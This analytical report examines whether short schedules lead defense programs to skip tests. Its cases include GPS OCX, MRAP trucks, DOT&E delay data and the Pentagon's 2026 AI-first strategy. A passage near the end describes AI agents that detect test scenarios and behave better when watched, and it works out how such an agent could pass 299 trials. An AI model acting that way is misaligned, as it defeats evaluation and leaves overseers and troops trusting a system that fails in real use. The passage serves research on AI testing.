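The Global Positioning System (GPS) depends on ground software that monitors the satellites, corrects their signals and sends them commands. In February 2010 the Air Force gave Raytheon an $886 million contract to replace that software with a system called OCX. The last part was due in March 2016, according to GAO's *GPS* (2015). Raytheon delivered it in July 2025, and the Pentagon cancelled the program on April 17, 2026. By January 2026 the program had cost about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), or more than $7 billion by GAO's count.

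Fifteen years should have been enough to test OCX, but the program office still needed several waivers to accept the delivery, GAO reported in July 2026. OCX still could not correct satellite clock drift as required. The backlog of defects grew when testers tried previously untested functions, such as maneuvering satellites in orbit. The Pentagon's developmental test officials supported accepting the system but rated its ability to survive a cyberattack as a high-risk area.

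Much of this had little to do with a deadline. Raytheon's engineering plans were incomplete, so its programmers kept redoing work and postponing the difficult parts to later versions. The Air Force also kept changing its requirements, and Raytheon officials estimated that nearly two-thirds of them had changed by mid-2012. Space Force officials later blamed the contractor's performance, which is fair but leaves out the government's share of the blame.

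There was a separate misunderstanding about cybersecurity. Raytheon expected the Air Force to waive some security requirements, as had been routine in earlier defense programs. The Air Force waived none, and Raytheon found that it had greatly underestimated the work. GAO does not tie the earlier waivers to tight deadlines, and granting them seems to have been a habit.

However, OCX was also rushed at several points. The Air Force awarded the contract before reviewing a preliminary design, partly to finish sooner. In January 2012 it moved up the schedule for the software for launching a new generation of satellites, because it expected the first satellite to be ready in May 2014. Raytheon had to redo its development plan two years into the work. The satellite was then delayed as well, and by 2015 the Air Force expected it in May 2017.

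A program can therefore be rushed even if it runs years late. Its total length is a poor measure of haste, and a better one compares the time the schedule allows with the time the work needs. In September 2013 the Air Force told its overseers that the main part of OCX would be ready in December 2016, 39 months later. An independent review team had forecast a date between February and July 2018, which was 53 to 58 months away. If the team was right, the schedule allowed between two thirds and three quarters of the time required. The work ended up taking about seven years longer than even the team had forecast.

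OCX is therefore only weak evidence that slow programs omit tests for reasons other than time pressure, though it is much better evidence that extra years do not fix bad engineering.

The final tests worked as intended. After accepting the software, the Space Force ran it with the satellites, ground antennas and receivers it would have to work with. GAO had warned in 2019 that this government testing, then planned to last seven months, could take twice as long because problems would surface late. Bloomberg Government's *More Problems Found in RTX's GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) reports that problems did surface, across all the subsystems. The commander in charge said they would have put existing GPS service at risk. The Space Force was able to stop because the old control system still worked, and engineers had been upgrading it in small steps for ten years.

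The Space Force now has to keep the old ground system running, although some satellites already in orbit can't make full use of their most advanced features without OCX. On November 20, 2026, it asked companies about a five-year contract to maintain and keep upgrading the old system. It plans to award the contract in mid-2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026).

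### The mine-resistant vehicles

The armored Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) trucks that the United States bought for Iraq and Afghanistan were far more urgent than OCX, and they went through all the main kinds of test. GAO reported that, as of July 2008, improvised bombs had caused about 75 percent of casualties in combat operations there. The Pentagon started the MRAP program in February 2007 and made it its top priority that May.

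Manufacturers had delivered 9,121 vehicles by May 2008, and the testers had nearly finished by July, according to GAO testimony reposted by DefenceTalk. The test office's report *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* records that testers completed developmental, live-fire and operational testing of all six vehicles in fiscal 2008.

The program bought and took delivery of thousands of vehicles while testing continued, which is concurrency on a large scale. But according to GAO's *MRAP Rapid Acquisition*, program officials said they still considered test results when placing orders, along with cost, production rates and other factors.

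The program planned to test a later all-terrain version in stages. The vehicle was to cover 2,000 miles in reliability tests before the first unit received it, and another 24,000 miles in developmental testing, according to the test office's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected All Terrain Vehicle (MRAP-ATV)*. By the zero-failure rule, 2,000 miles without a breakdown would show with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle breaks down less than once every 670 miles. Completing all 26,000 miles without a breakdown would raise that figure to about 8,700 miles. The Army was willing to defer most of the reliability evidence because breakdowns were a smaller problem than failure to stop a bomb. However, the tests before fielding would also give only limited information about safety and survivability.

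Good planning was only one reason the MRAP program kept testing despite its extreme hurry. SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) points out that South Africa had already developed the technology. The program also had about $22.7 billion and a priority rating that gave manufacturers better access to scarce materials. This suggests haste does more damage when a program has neither mature technology nor plenty of money, as is true of many hurried programs, although one success cannot show which advantage mattered most.

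Armor is also easier to test than software, because testers can set off a bomb under a few hulls and learn a good deal about the rest. Software that passes a hundred trials may still fail on the next because two users pressed a button at the same moment.

It is hard to find a software program as urgent and as well documented as the trucks. The nearest case is the Patriot missile system after it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) reports that the Army changed the software and then gave each major new version an operational test with users. This shows that the military can keep testing updates to a system in active service. But the Patriot had no short deadline like the trucks'. Its full-rate production decision was at least 15 years late, and the Army kept buying missiles without that decision.

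### What waiting cost

Before the MRAP program began, the Marine Corps had chosen a more heavily armored Humvee to protect troops from roadside bombs. For the next 18 months, commanders kept asking for vehicles with better protection against mines. Some of the soldiers and Marines hurt in that time would very likely have been safe in a better vehicle, though nobody can say how many.

That time seems to have been spent deciding what to buy rather than testing it. But the same reasoning applies to tests. A three-month trial leaves troops with their old equipment for three more months, and someone may die as a result. Accident investigators identify the people a faulty system killed but rarely those who died because a sound one arrived late, so the public record understates the harm caution can do.

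### How companies keep their dates

GAO often cites successful companies as proof that speed and testing are compatible. For *Best Practices* (2000), its auditors studied firms including Boeing, Intel and General Electric. Nearly all the firms they visited had at some point gone through what one firm called "late-cycle churn", a scramble to fix a serious problem found late in development.

Leading companies now review the case for each product at least every six months, according to GAO's 2026 account. They hold back most of the money until they have a tested design for a basic version, and they test prototypes with the hardware and software working together. If a feature is not ready, they move it to a later version.

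The companies keep their dates by giving up features, and that habit may matter most. A manager who can't move the date or drop a feature has little left to cut except the tests. Pentagon programs more often fix the requirements at the start, and the newer acquisition pathways have not changed this enough. GAO's Shelby Oakley told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in June 2025 that those pathways had helped some programs start faster, but GAO was not seeing them finish faster.

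GAO picked companies known for their success, which weakens the comparison. It leaves out firms that tested early and still went bankrupt, as well as firms that skipped tests and did well.

### Why programs run late

Program managers sometimes say that testing is what makes them late. In 2014 the independent test office examined this complaint. DOT&E started from the 320 programs on its oversight list and studied 115 that had slipped by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. For each one it recorded every cause that contributed to the delay, so the figures add up to more than 115:

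| Cause of delay | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problems that testing revealed | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 | 23% |

All 26 programs in the last row had at least one other cause of delay. An earlier Pentagon review reached a similar result. In 37 of 40 delayed programs, testing had revealed problems that took time to fix, according to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011). Testing itself delayed seven of the 40 but was never the main cause, according to ExecutiveGov.

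The test office stood to benefit from these findings. Inside Defense noted that the 2014 briefing could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The findings are still believable, partly because Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, also signed the 2011 memo and had no reason to favor the test office.

In 17 of the 115 programs, performance problems surfaced only in operational testing, so a manager who cancelled that test to save time would probably have given troops a system with undetected problems. Sixteen of the Navy's 43 delayed programs had trouble carrying out tests, often because a ship, a target or the system itself was not available. This supports one of the rival explanations, that a test can be missing because the Navy lacked what it needed to run it.

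But the office studied the causes of delay, not the causes of missing tests, so its sample would leave out a program that skipped half its trials and finished on time.

DOT&E (2011) summarizes an Institute for Defense Analyses review of 41 delayed programs. Two-thirds had performance problems in developmental testing, and more than half of those also had problems in operational testing. Some may have entered operational testing before engineers had fixed the earlier problems, and some may have run into new ones.

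The harm from concurrency, or overlapping tests with production, is clearer. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that oversight of operational testing had caused only limited increases in cost and schedule. Concurrency did more harm, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015). When a late test revealed a fault, the program faced more testing, a production delay and repairs to the units it had already built. The ground-based missile defense system had all three. This evidence comes from individual cases rather than a controlled comparison, and the MRAP purchase shows that the benefits of concurrency can outweigh the harm.

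### Time pressure in ordinary software work

Civilian researchers have studied the effect of deadlines on software more directly. For *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) screened 5,414 sources, kept 102 papers, and compared those that had measured results in companies or experiments.

Seven papers found that time pressure made development more efficient, two found that it raised efficiency up to a point and then lowered it, and two found that it made work less efficient. Nine papers found that quality declined under time pressure and three found that it improved, though two of those three results were statistically indistinguishable from no effect. These counts don't show how much quality falls. Some of the experiments used students, and none of the findings is specific to weapons software.

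Several of the studies address missing checks specifically. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75 percent named time pressure as an obstacle, making it the most common answer. In another survey, of eight failed projects, six teams had left out quality checks because of overly aggressive delivery dates. Developers told interviewers that people under pressure work harder but start to omit code reviews, unit tests and documentation. Engineers at one telecommunications company named time pressure as the root cause of 40 percent of defects.

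Other results suggest otherwise. One study of company projects found no significant increase in defects when managers had shortened the schedule. In one experiment, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, contrary to what the Air Force's reports on OCX suggest. The students in the experiment had no budget to lose, so the Air Force's reports are probably the better guide to military programs.

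In an experiment in manual testing, testers with less time found fewer defects each but more per hour. The researchers calculated that a team combining the work of several hurried testers could find about as many defects with 59 percent less effort, or 71 percent more defects with the same effort. Hurrying the testers is therefore very different from cancelling the test. A program with two weeks left might do better with six testers for two days each than with one for the whole two weeks, though the six would report some defects twice.

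Kuutila and colleagues also found that time pressure usually came from a bad estimate of the work. OCX fits this pattern, since the Air Force eventually recognized that the program had started with too low a bid. In such cases the short schedule does cause tests to be dropped, but a better estimate at the start would have prevented both problems.

### The programs nobody counts

Audits cannot show how often cutting a test does harm, because they mostly describe programs that went wrong. Suppose auditors examine 30 failed programs and find that 20 had cut a test. If 100 programs had cut a test and 100 had not, the failure rates would be 20 percent and 10 percent, so cutting tests would appear to double the risk. But if 400 had cut a test and 100 had not, the rates would be 5 percent and 10 percent, and the programs that cut tests would have failed half as often. The auditors would find 20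 out of 30 in both cases, so they also need the number of programs that cut a test and came to no harm, which no public source provides.

GAO chooses programs for its annual assessment by cost and acquisition status rather than by whether they are in trouble, so its figures on delays and immature technology are more representative than figures from troubled programs alone. However, the assessment rarely includes small, cheap programs, and software bought quickly is often both.

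Secrecy also limits the evidence. The test office left a small number of programs out of its 2014 study because the results would have been classified, and in 2026 it took its annual reports off its public website. The missing material could include successes as well as failures, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

### How strong the evidence is for each check

The evidence that short schedules caused shortcuts is moderate for verification and testing, and weaker elsewhere. The Osprey and THAAD records both link missing tests to the schedule, and the civilian surveys describe this as common. Short schedules probably lead many programs to skip tests, but nobody has measured how many, or how often those programs would have run the tests with more time.

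The evidence that short schedules caused gaps in cybersecurity review is weak. The memo about Next Generation Command and Control blamed a rush, but testers had earlier found basic flaws in weapons from much slower programs. More time alone would probably not have made security good, though haste can make it worse.

The evidence that short schedules caused the omissions is weakest for safety review. It is unclear from the record whether schedule pressure was the deciding factor in the Chinook case. The Patriot's identification fault seems to have come more from long neglect than from haste, and the public accounts of the Navy's boat accidents do not identify any skipped safety check.

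## How the Pentagon now buys and checks AI

The imaginary fire-request application has so far been ordinary software, which follows rules its engineers wrote. Suppose the Army adds an AI model that scans drone video, marks anything that looks like an enemy rocket launcher and drafts a fire request for it. The model learned what a launcher looks like from thousands of labelled pictures rather than from written rules, so engineers can't verify it by comparing its code with a specification.

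The Defense Department already uses many such models. Officials of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its work on AI, had counted 378 uses by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published that October. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they thought the real number was probably higher. One of the best known uses is Maven, a project begun in 2017 that finds objects in images and video and flags possible targets for people to assess. Another, GenAI.mil, has offered commercial language models to the department's workforce since December 2025. Engineers also use AI to help write ordinary military software, and the department set procedures for that in September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

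The department buys its most advanced models from companies. In July 2025 it signed flexible prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put more AI tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026).

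### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its current approach in a strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert to contractors. The strategy tells every part of the department to become an "AI-first" force. Counting from the day of signature, its time limits give these dates:

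| Deadline in 2026 | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| February 8 | Each service, command and agency names at least three AI projects to speed up and hands over a catalog of its data; each service chief and combatant commander names an AI lead |
| March 10 | Each component submits a plan for hiring and training AI staff |
| April 9 | The CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| July 8 | Contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language |
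| July 9 | Users give the first demonstrations of seven lead projects |

GenAI.mil is one of the seven lead projects. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to help commanders with tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into weapons "in hours not years". Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month.

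The strategy also requires the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. The department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. As written, the rule requires vendors to make fast deployment possible, but the department could still decide that a particular model is not ready.

The public memorandum sets no date for a test plan or a test report. It directs the CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. Measuring use would not show a model's mistakes, because a confident wrong answer counts as much as a right one, though a good measure of effect would include them.

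The number of GenAI.mil users grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43 percent of the workforce, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. These figures came from Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also described having the tool draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The growth suggests that people find GenAI.mil useful, but it is not evidence that the drafts are accurate, which matters because Congress uses such reports to oversee the department. If a staff member spent 20 hours verifying the five-hour draft, the job would still take only an eighth of the original time.

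### Why the department is in a hurry

The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In its most quoted sentence, Hegseth judged that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend, so Hegseth seems to accept models that sometimes act in unintended ways. He could also mean agreement among the department's offices, which would be a much milder claim.

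Michael has argued that the department historically underused AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). He also said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Hegseth complained in a January speech that staffing and committee cycles took months and years. In June 2026, President Trump also ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

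People with no stake in the strategy have made some of the same complaints. For its April 2026 review, GAO interviewed officials at five federal agencies, and officials at all five said that traditional purchasing was a poor fit for the speed of AI development. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract could take two years to award, and that by then an agency was no longer buying innovation. The strategy's argument about old models is also reasonable. If newer models are more capable and robust, as the department believes, a unit that waits a year for a full evaluation spends that year with a worse tool.

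However, the memorandum gives no estimate of either risk, and it applies one judgment to very different uses. Speed is probably worth some imperfection in a language model that drafts supply reports, because a clerk can catch its mistakes the next morning. But the strategy gives no reason to think the same is true of a model that marks launchers for artillery, where a mistake can get a friendly crew killed within minutes.

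### The board that can waive requirements

Under the strategy, Michael's office must set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. The board may waive any requirement not set by statute and can refer other obstacles to higher officials for immediate resolution. The strategy lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification as "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. In his speech, Hegseth called the group a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said the department now treated these barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

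That wording reverses part of Hegseth's earlier argument. In November 2025 he proposed accepting more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk. Two months later, he counted a slow test as an operational risk in itself. But a test that reveals how a model fails in the field also reduces operational risk, so a board that considers only the delay will overlook that benefit.

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it can't waive the law on operational testing of major weapon programs. But that law doesn't cover middle-tier and software programs, which are the most likely routes for buying AI quickly. Many of the remaining checks on those purchases come from the department's own policies, which the board appears to have the authority to waive.

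*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that the board turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. This is a persuasive description of the board's powers, but the harm depends on which requirements the board waives. It could drop a duplicate security form and save a month without losing a useful check, or it could drop the only trial with jammed radios. The strategy does not require the board to publish or explain its waivers, so outsiders may be unable to tell the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

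The arrangement also gives one official competing responsibilities. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to Michael's office instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. His office therefore supervises the people who must deploy models quickly, the people responsible for the department's policy on trustworthy AI, and the board that waives requirements. It also oversees the standards for developmental testing of autonomous weapons. A single office can balance speed against safety faster than three can, but a tester whose result would delay a lead project reports to the same leadership as the project.

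### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no help from an operator. Whatever the acquisition pathway, the services must verify these weapons and put them through realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that it keeps each attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it breaks off the attack or asks the operator for input if it can't.

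An earlier version of the directive called for tests that would "ensure" these things. CNAS (2023) described the new wording as a softer requirement. It is also a more realistic one, because no affordable number of trials can ensure that a weapon never attacks the wrong target.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before fielding. For example, a drone that searches a valley and strikes any armored vehicle it recognizes would need both approvals. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. Michael is the third official in the review before development, and his counterpart for acquisition replaces him in the review before fielding.

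Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, although they still need testing. These include semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator chooses the targets, and operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons target objects, not people. A new system that worked like the Patriot would probably qualify for the second exemption, even though Patriots under nominal human supervision mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing those aboard.

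The directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. The model that marks launchers on drone video only recommends a target, and an officer decides whether to fire. The Army could treat the model as outside the directive or as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and neither classification would trigger the senior review. Yet if a tired officer approves every recommendation within two seconds, the model is in effect choosing the targets. The same problem could arise with Maven, which also flags targets for people to assess.

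Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that high-level officials can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". It also quoted a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The department may have been building no weapons that the review covers, or it may have found an exemption for each one. The statement is also seven years old, and the department is now pushing autonomy much harder. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command focused on autonomous warfare.

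Legal commentator Noah Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be clearer, but that they should be updated rather than rewritten from scratch. The definitions matter to a program with a deadline because calling a weapon semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of approval.

The directive leaves detailed test methods to other offices. The CDAO issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the independent test office, which Hegseth cut sharply in 2025, develops standards for operational tests. A separate manual covers operational testing of systems that use AI.

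### What happened to Responsible AI

The department's main policy for AI in general is "Responsible AI". In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles: its use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliable means that an AI system has well-defined uses and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life. A May 2021 memorandum added six tenets for applying the principles, and a 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort.

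The tenets mainly concern oversight, verification, monitoring of systems in use and cooperation with allies, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). They are weaker than the directive on weapons. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's audit, told NPR that the tenets were in "a memo", not a department instruction, but that people who build AI at the Pentagon understood they were important.

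The January 2026 strategy's section on "clarifying" Responsible AI bars the department from using models with ideological tuning that makes their answers less truthful, or models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. It also orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. The section does not mention testing or monitoring. The 2020 principles remain part of Directive 3000.09, but a program manager who reads only the strategy could conclude that a responsible model is simply one without vendor restrictions.

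The department reasonably wants "any lawful use" in its contracts so that commanders don't discover during an operation that a vendor's terms of service forbid a use they need. But a use can be lawful without anyone having tested the model for it. A company's ban on using its chatbot to choose artillery targets may reflect the chatbot's limitations. According to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, the clause shifts the job of managing such risks to the government, which then needs its own testers.

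### Why AI is harder to check than ordinary software

Engineers can specify exactly what a function that converts map coordinates should return, but they can't list every angle, shadow and camouflage net that a model for recognizing rocket launchers might encounter. Instead, they specify a set of labelled pictures and a required score. The score must be chosen carefully, because a model that is 99 percent accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which ten are launchers. A model that recognizes 99 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else will find nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 100 other vehicles. If it requested fire on every vehicle it flagged, only about one in eleven requests would target a launcher.

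Language models are even harder to test, because two competent officers may disagree about whether a campaign plan is good. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist.

AI is also unusually sensitive to changes in conditions. An ordinary program that adds two numbers correctly in Arizona will do the same in Norway, but the launcher model might recognize 95 percent of launchers against sand and only 70 percent against snow. If nine tenths of the test pictures show desert and the rest show snow, it will average 92.5 percent in testing. In a winter war where nine tenths of the pictures show snow, the same model will average 72.5 percent. The enemy will also try to make conditions worse, for example with decoys.

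The Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian agency, has already had this problem with a model it used to assess storm damage from aerial images. Agency officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwellings. They expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images.

Frequent updates make test results go out of date. Retraining a model can change its answers anywhere, including on tasks that nobody meant to alter, so testers have less idea where to look than they do after an engineer changes ten lines of ordinary code. Suppose a planning assistant gets a new model every 90 days, and the department puts each one into use 30 days after release. If independent testers need 60 days from release, staffs will plan operations with an unevaluated model for a third of its time in service. If the testers need 120 days, they will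 finish their report on the day the model is replaced.

Automated tests can shorten that delay. The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, repeatedly runs leading models through the same tests and compares the results over time.

For autonomous weapons, the 30-day goal could also conflict with Directive 3000.09. The directive requires new senior reviews, before development and again before fielding, if a weapon's algorithms change so much that the weapon falls outside its original approval. Someone would have to decide whether each new model changes the weapon that much, and program managers trying to update monthly would have a strong reason to say it doesn't.

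Testers also often need information that only the vendor has. An Air Force office told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the October audit. Suppose the Navy tests a model that identifies ships, and half of the test photographs were also in the vendor's training data. If the model gets all of those right and 80 percent of the new ones, it will score 90 percent in the test and 80 percent at sea. Without a list of the training photographs, the testers can't predict or explain the drop. Guidance from the White House budget office says that agencies should test with data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles the data in real use.

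Finally, some advanced language models can recognize signs that they are in a test, and they may then behave better than they would in real work. Imagine an AI agent that drafts orders for a division and must never send one to the guns without an officer's approval. The testers' scenario has invented unit names, unusually tidy maps and a convenient temptation to break the rule. Suppose the agent would break it in 2 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Its failure rate in testing is then only 0.2 percent. The chance that it gets through 299 trials without breaking the rule is

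(1 − 0.002)^299 ≈ 0.55

Under the zero-failure rule, 299 trials without a failure indicate a failure rate below 1 percent. The agent's real failure rate is 2 percent, yet it has better than even odds of passing. Making the trials harder to distinguish from real work would help more than adding trials of the same kind. GAO's April 2026 review discusses AI testing at some length but does not address this problem.

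All five difficulties make it more important to monitor a model after deployment. Monitoring can catch failures in snow, changes in behavior after retraining, and agents that act differently once testing ends, but only after the system is in use.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

For its October 2026 audit, GAO asked, among other things, whether projects planned to do such monitoring. It surveyed ten parts of the department from June 12 to August 14, 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three intelligence and threat-reduction agencies. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

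| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Has the component set up an oversight body in its guidance? | Nine had done so or begun to |

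GAO warned that the results do not represent the department as a whole. Each component reported on a single case, and ten cases are less than 3 percent of the 378. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show what the strategy changed.

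Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so an office that doesn't yet know how it will monitor a prototype may work it out later. The four offices that identified no operational risks are more worrying than the six that did. An AI system that recognizes targets or processes surveillance will make mistakes, so an office that has found no risks may not have looked hard. Still, EconoTimes reports that every component had taken at least one step on the governance tenet, which suggests the services did not simply ignore the policy.

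The central staff available to help was small. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials said the division was unlikely to fill the rest while it was reorganizing. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its members were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they ran into problems during those months that they would have liked to discuss with others. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other components' practices while it was designing its own oversight. The council has since resumed meeting, but GAO found that it still had no charter and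 was "at risk of lapsing again".

According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps also told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The department has since agreed with eight companies to put more models on classified networks. If the Marine Corps still lacked the tools by then, marines could have had the latest models on those networks without the means to assess them.

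GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both. On October 22, only eight days after the report came out, a GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither. The Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked about its timetable.

### Contracts that leave out the test

Testers can use only what the contract entitles them to, which makes GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchases useful. GAO examined 13 purchases by four federal agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle, and an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure and provide testing services. The sample was again small and deliberately chosen, so it doesn't represent all AI purchases.

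Maven is the clearest case of haste. Officials of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the program, told GAO that the department first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries because the contracts did not clearly define what the vendors had to deliver. The agency has been adding measures of model performance before it awards follow-on contracts. GAO does not report that the missing requirements led to a wrong target.

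Maven's managers also found a sensible way to move quickly by giving fairly small contracts to several vendors and testing their products before committing to a larger purchase. This limited the loss from a bad choice and gave the agency test results while it could still choose another vendor.

The best example of a deadline limiting testing comes from outside the military. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one and met its deadlines, but that contract did not let it require further testing from the vendor after the award. A military buyer who orders a model through an existing agreement to save time could easily make the same mistake if the agreement has no testing clause.

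Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined systematically recorded what it had learned or required staff to do so. The emergency agency did not document its model's trouble with different dwellings, then kept the same vendor for another year. Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention model because the improvement was too small to justify the cost, but recorded no lessons for its other projects in the same field.

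GAO asked the Defense Department to require its officials to collect such lessons, including contract clauses that worked, and to share them through a government-wide repository. The department agreed. If it follows through, an office buying a target-recognition model on a short schedule could read Maven's performance requirements before signing a contract.

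## What the record predicts for an AI purchase with a short deadline

Suppose an Army division buys a language model to help its intelligence staff. Each night the model reads reports from drones, patrols and intercepted radio messages. By morning it has summarized them and proposed 200 targets, and an officer reviews every proposal before it goes to the artillery. The vendor released the model to the public on June 1. Under the January 2026 strategy, new models should be deployable within 30 days of release, so the program manager has promised to have this one running by July 1.

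That is very fast by past standards. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, available on its cloud for top-secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

### What 30 days of testing can show

The testers first have to define a serious error. They might count any proposal to fire on friendly troops, civilians or a site the commander has put off limits. An analyst scores a trial by reading the reports behind the proposal and deciding whether the proposal is sound, which takes about an hour and a half. Eight analysts can score 40 trials a day, or 1,200 in 30 days.

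If the analysts find no serious errors in the 1,200 trials, the zero-failure rule puts the error rate below 0.25 percent with 95 percent confidence. A single error would raise that limit to about 0.4 percent. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, the analysts would need 2,995 trials without an error, which would take 75 days.

The program is unlikely to get all 30 days for testing. Installing the model on a classified network and preparing the test cases might take ten days, and writing the report and making the decision another five. The vendor might also send an update before testing ends.

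| How the time is spent | Error-free trials of the final version | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Bad proposals a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days of testing | 3,000 | 0.1% or more | 6 |
| 30 days of testing | 1,200 | 0.25% or more | 15 |
| 15 days of testing | 600 | 0.5% or more | 30 |
| 15 days, but an update arrives with five days left and the testers start again | 200 | 1.5% or more | 90 |

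The testers can reuse some of their work after an update by running the old cases on the new version, as long as the vendor has not trained that version on them. Target proposals are easy to compare because each consists of a location and a type of target, so the analysts need to score only the ones that changed. The summaries are harder to compare because a new version will word nearly all of them differently, and the analysts will have to read them again.

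### What automated scoring adds

A second AI model could score the trials, perhaps 10,000 in a night, which would take the eight analysts 250 days. If it found no serious errors, the rule would put the rate of errors that the scoring model can recognize below 0.03 percent. If both models mistake the same farm machine for a rocket launcher, the scoring model will mark that answer correct every time, no matter how many trials are run.

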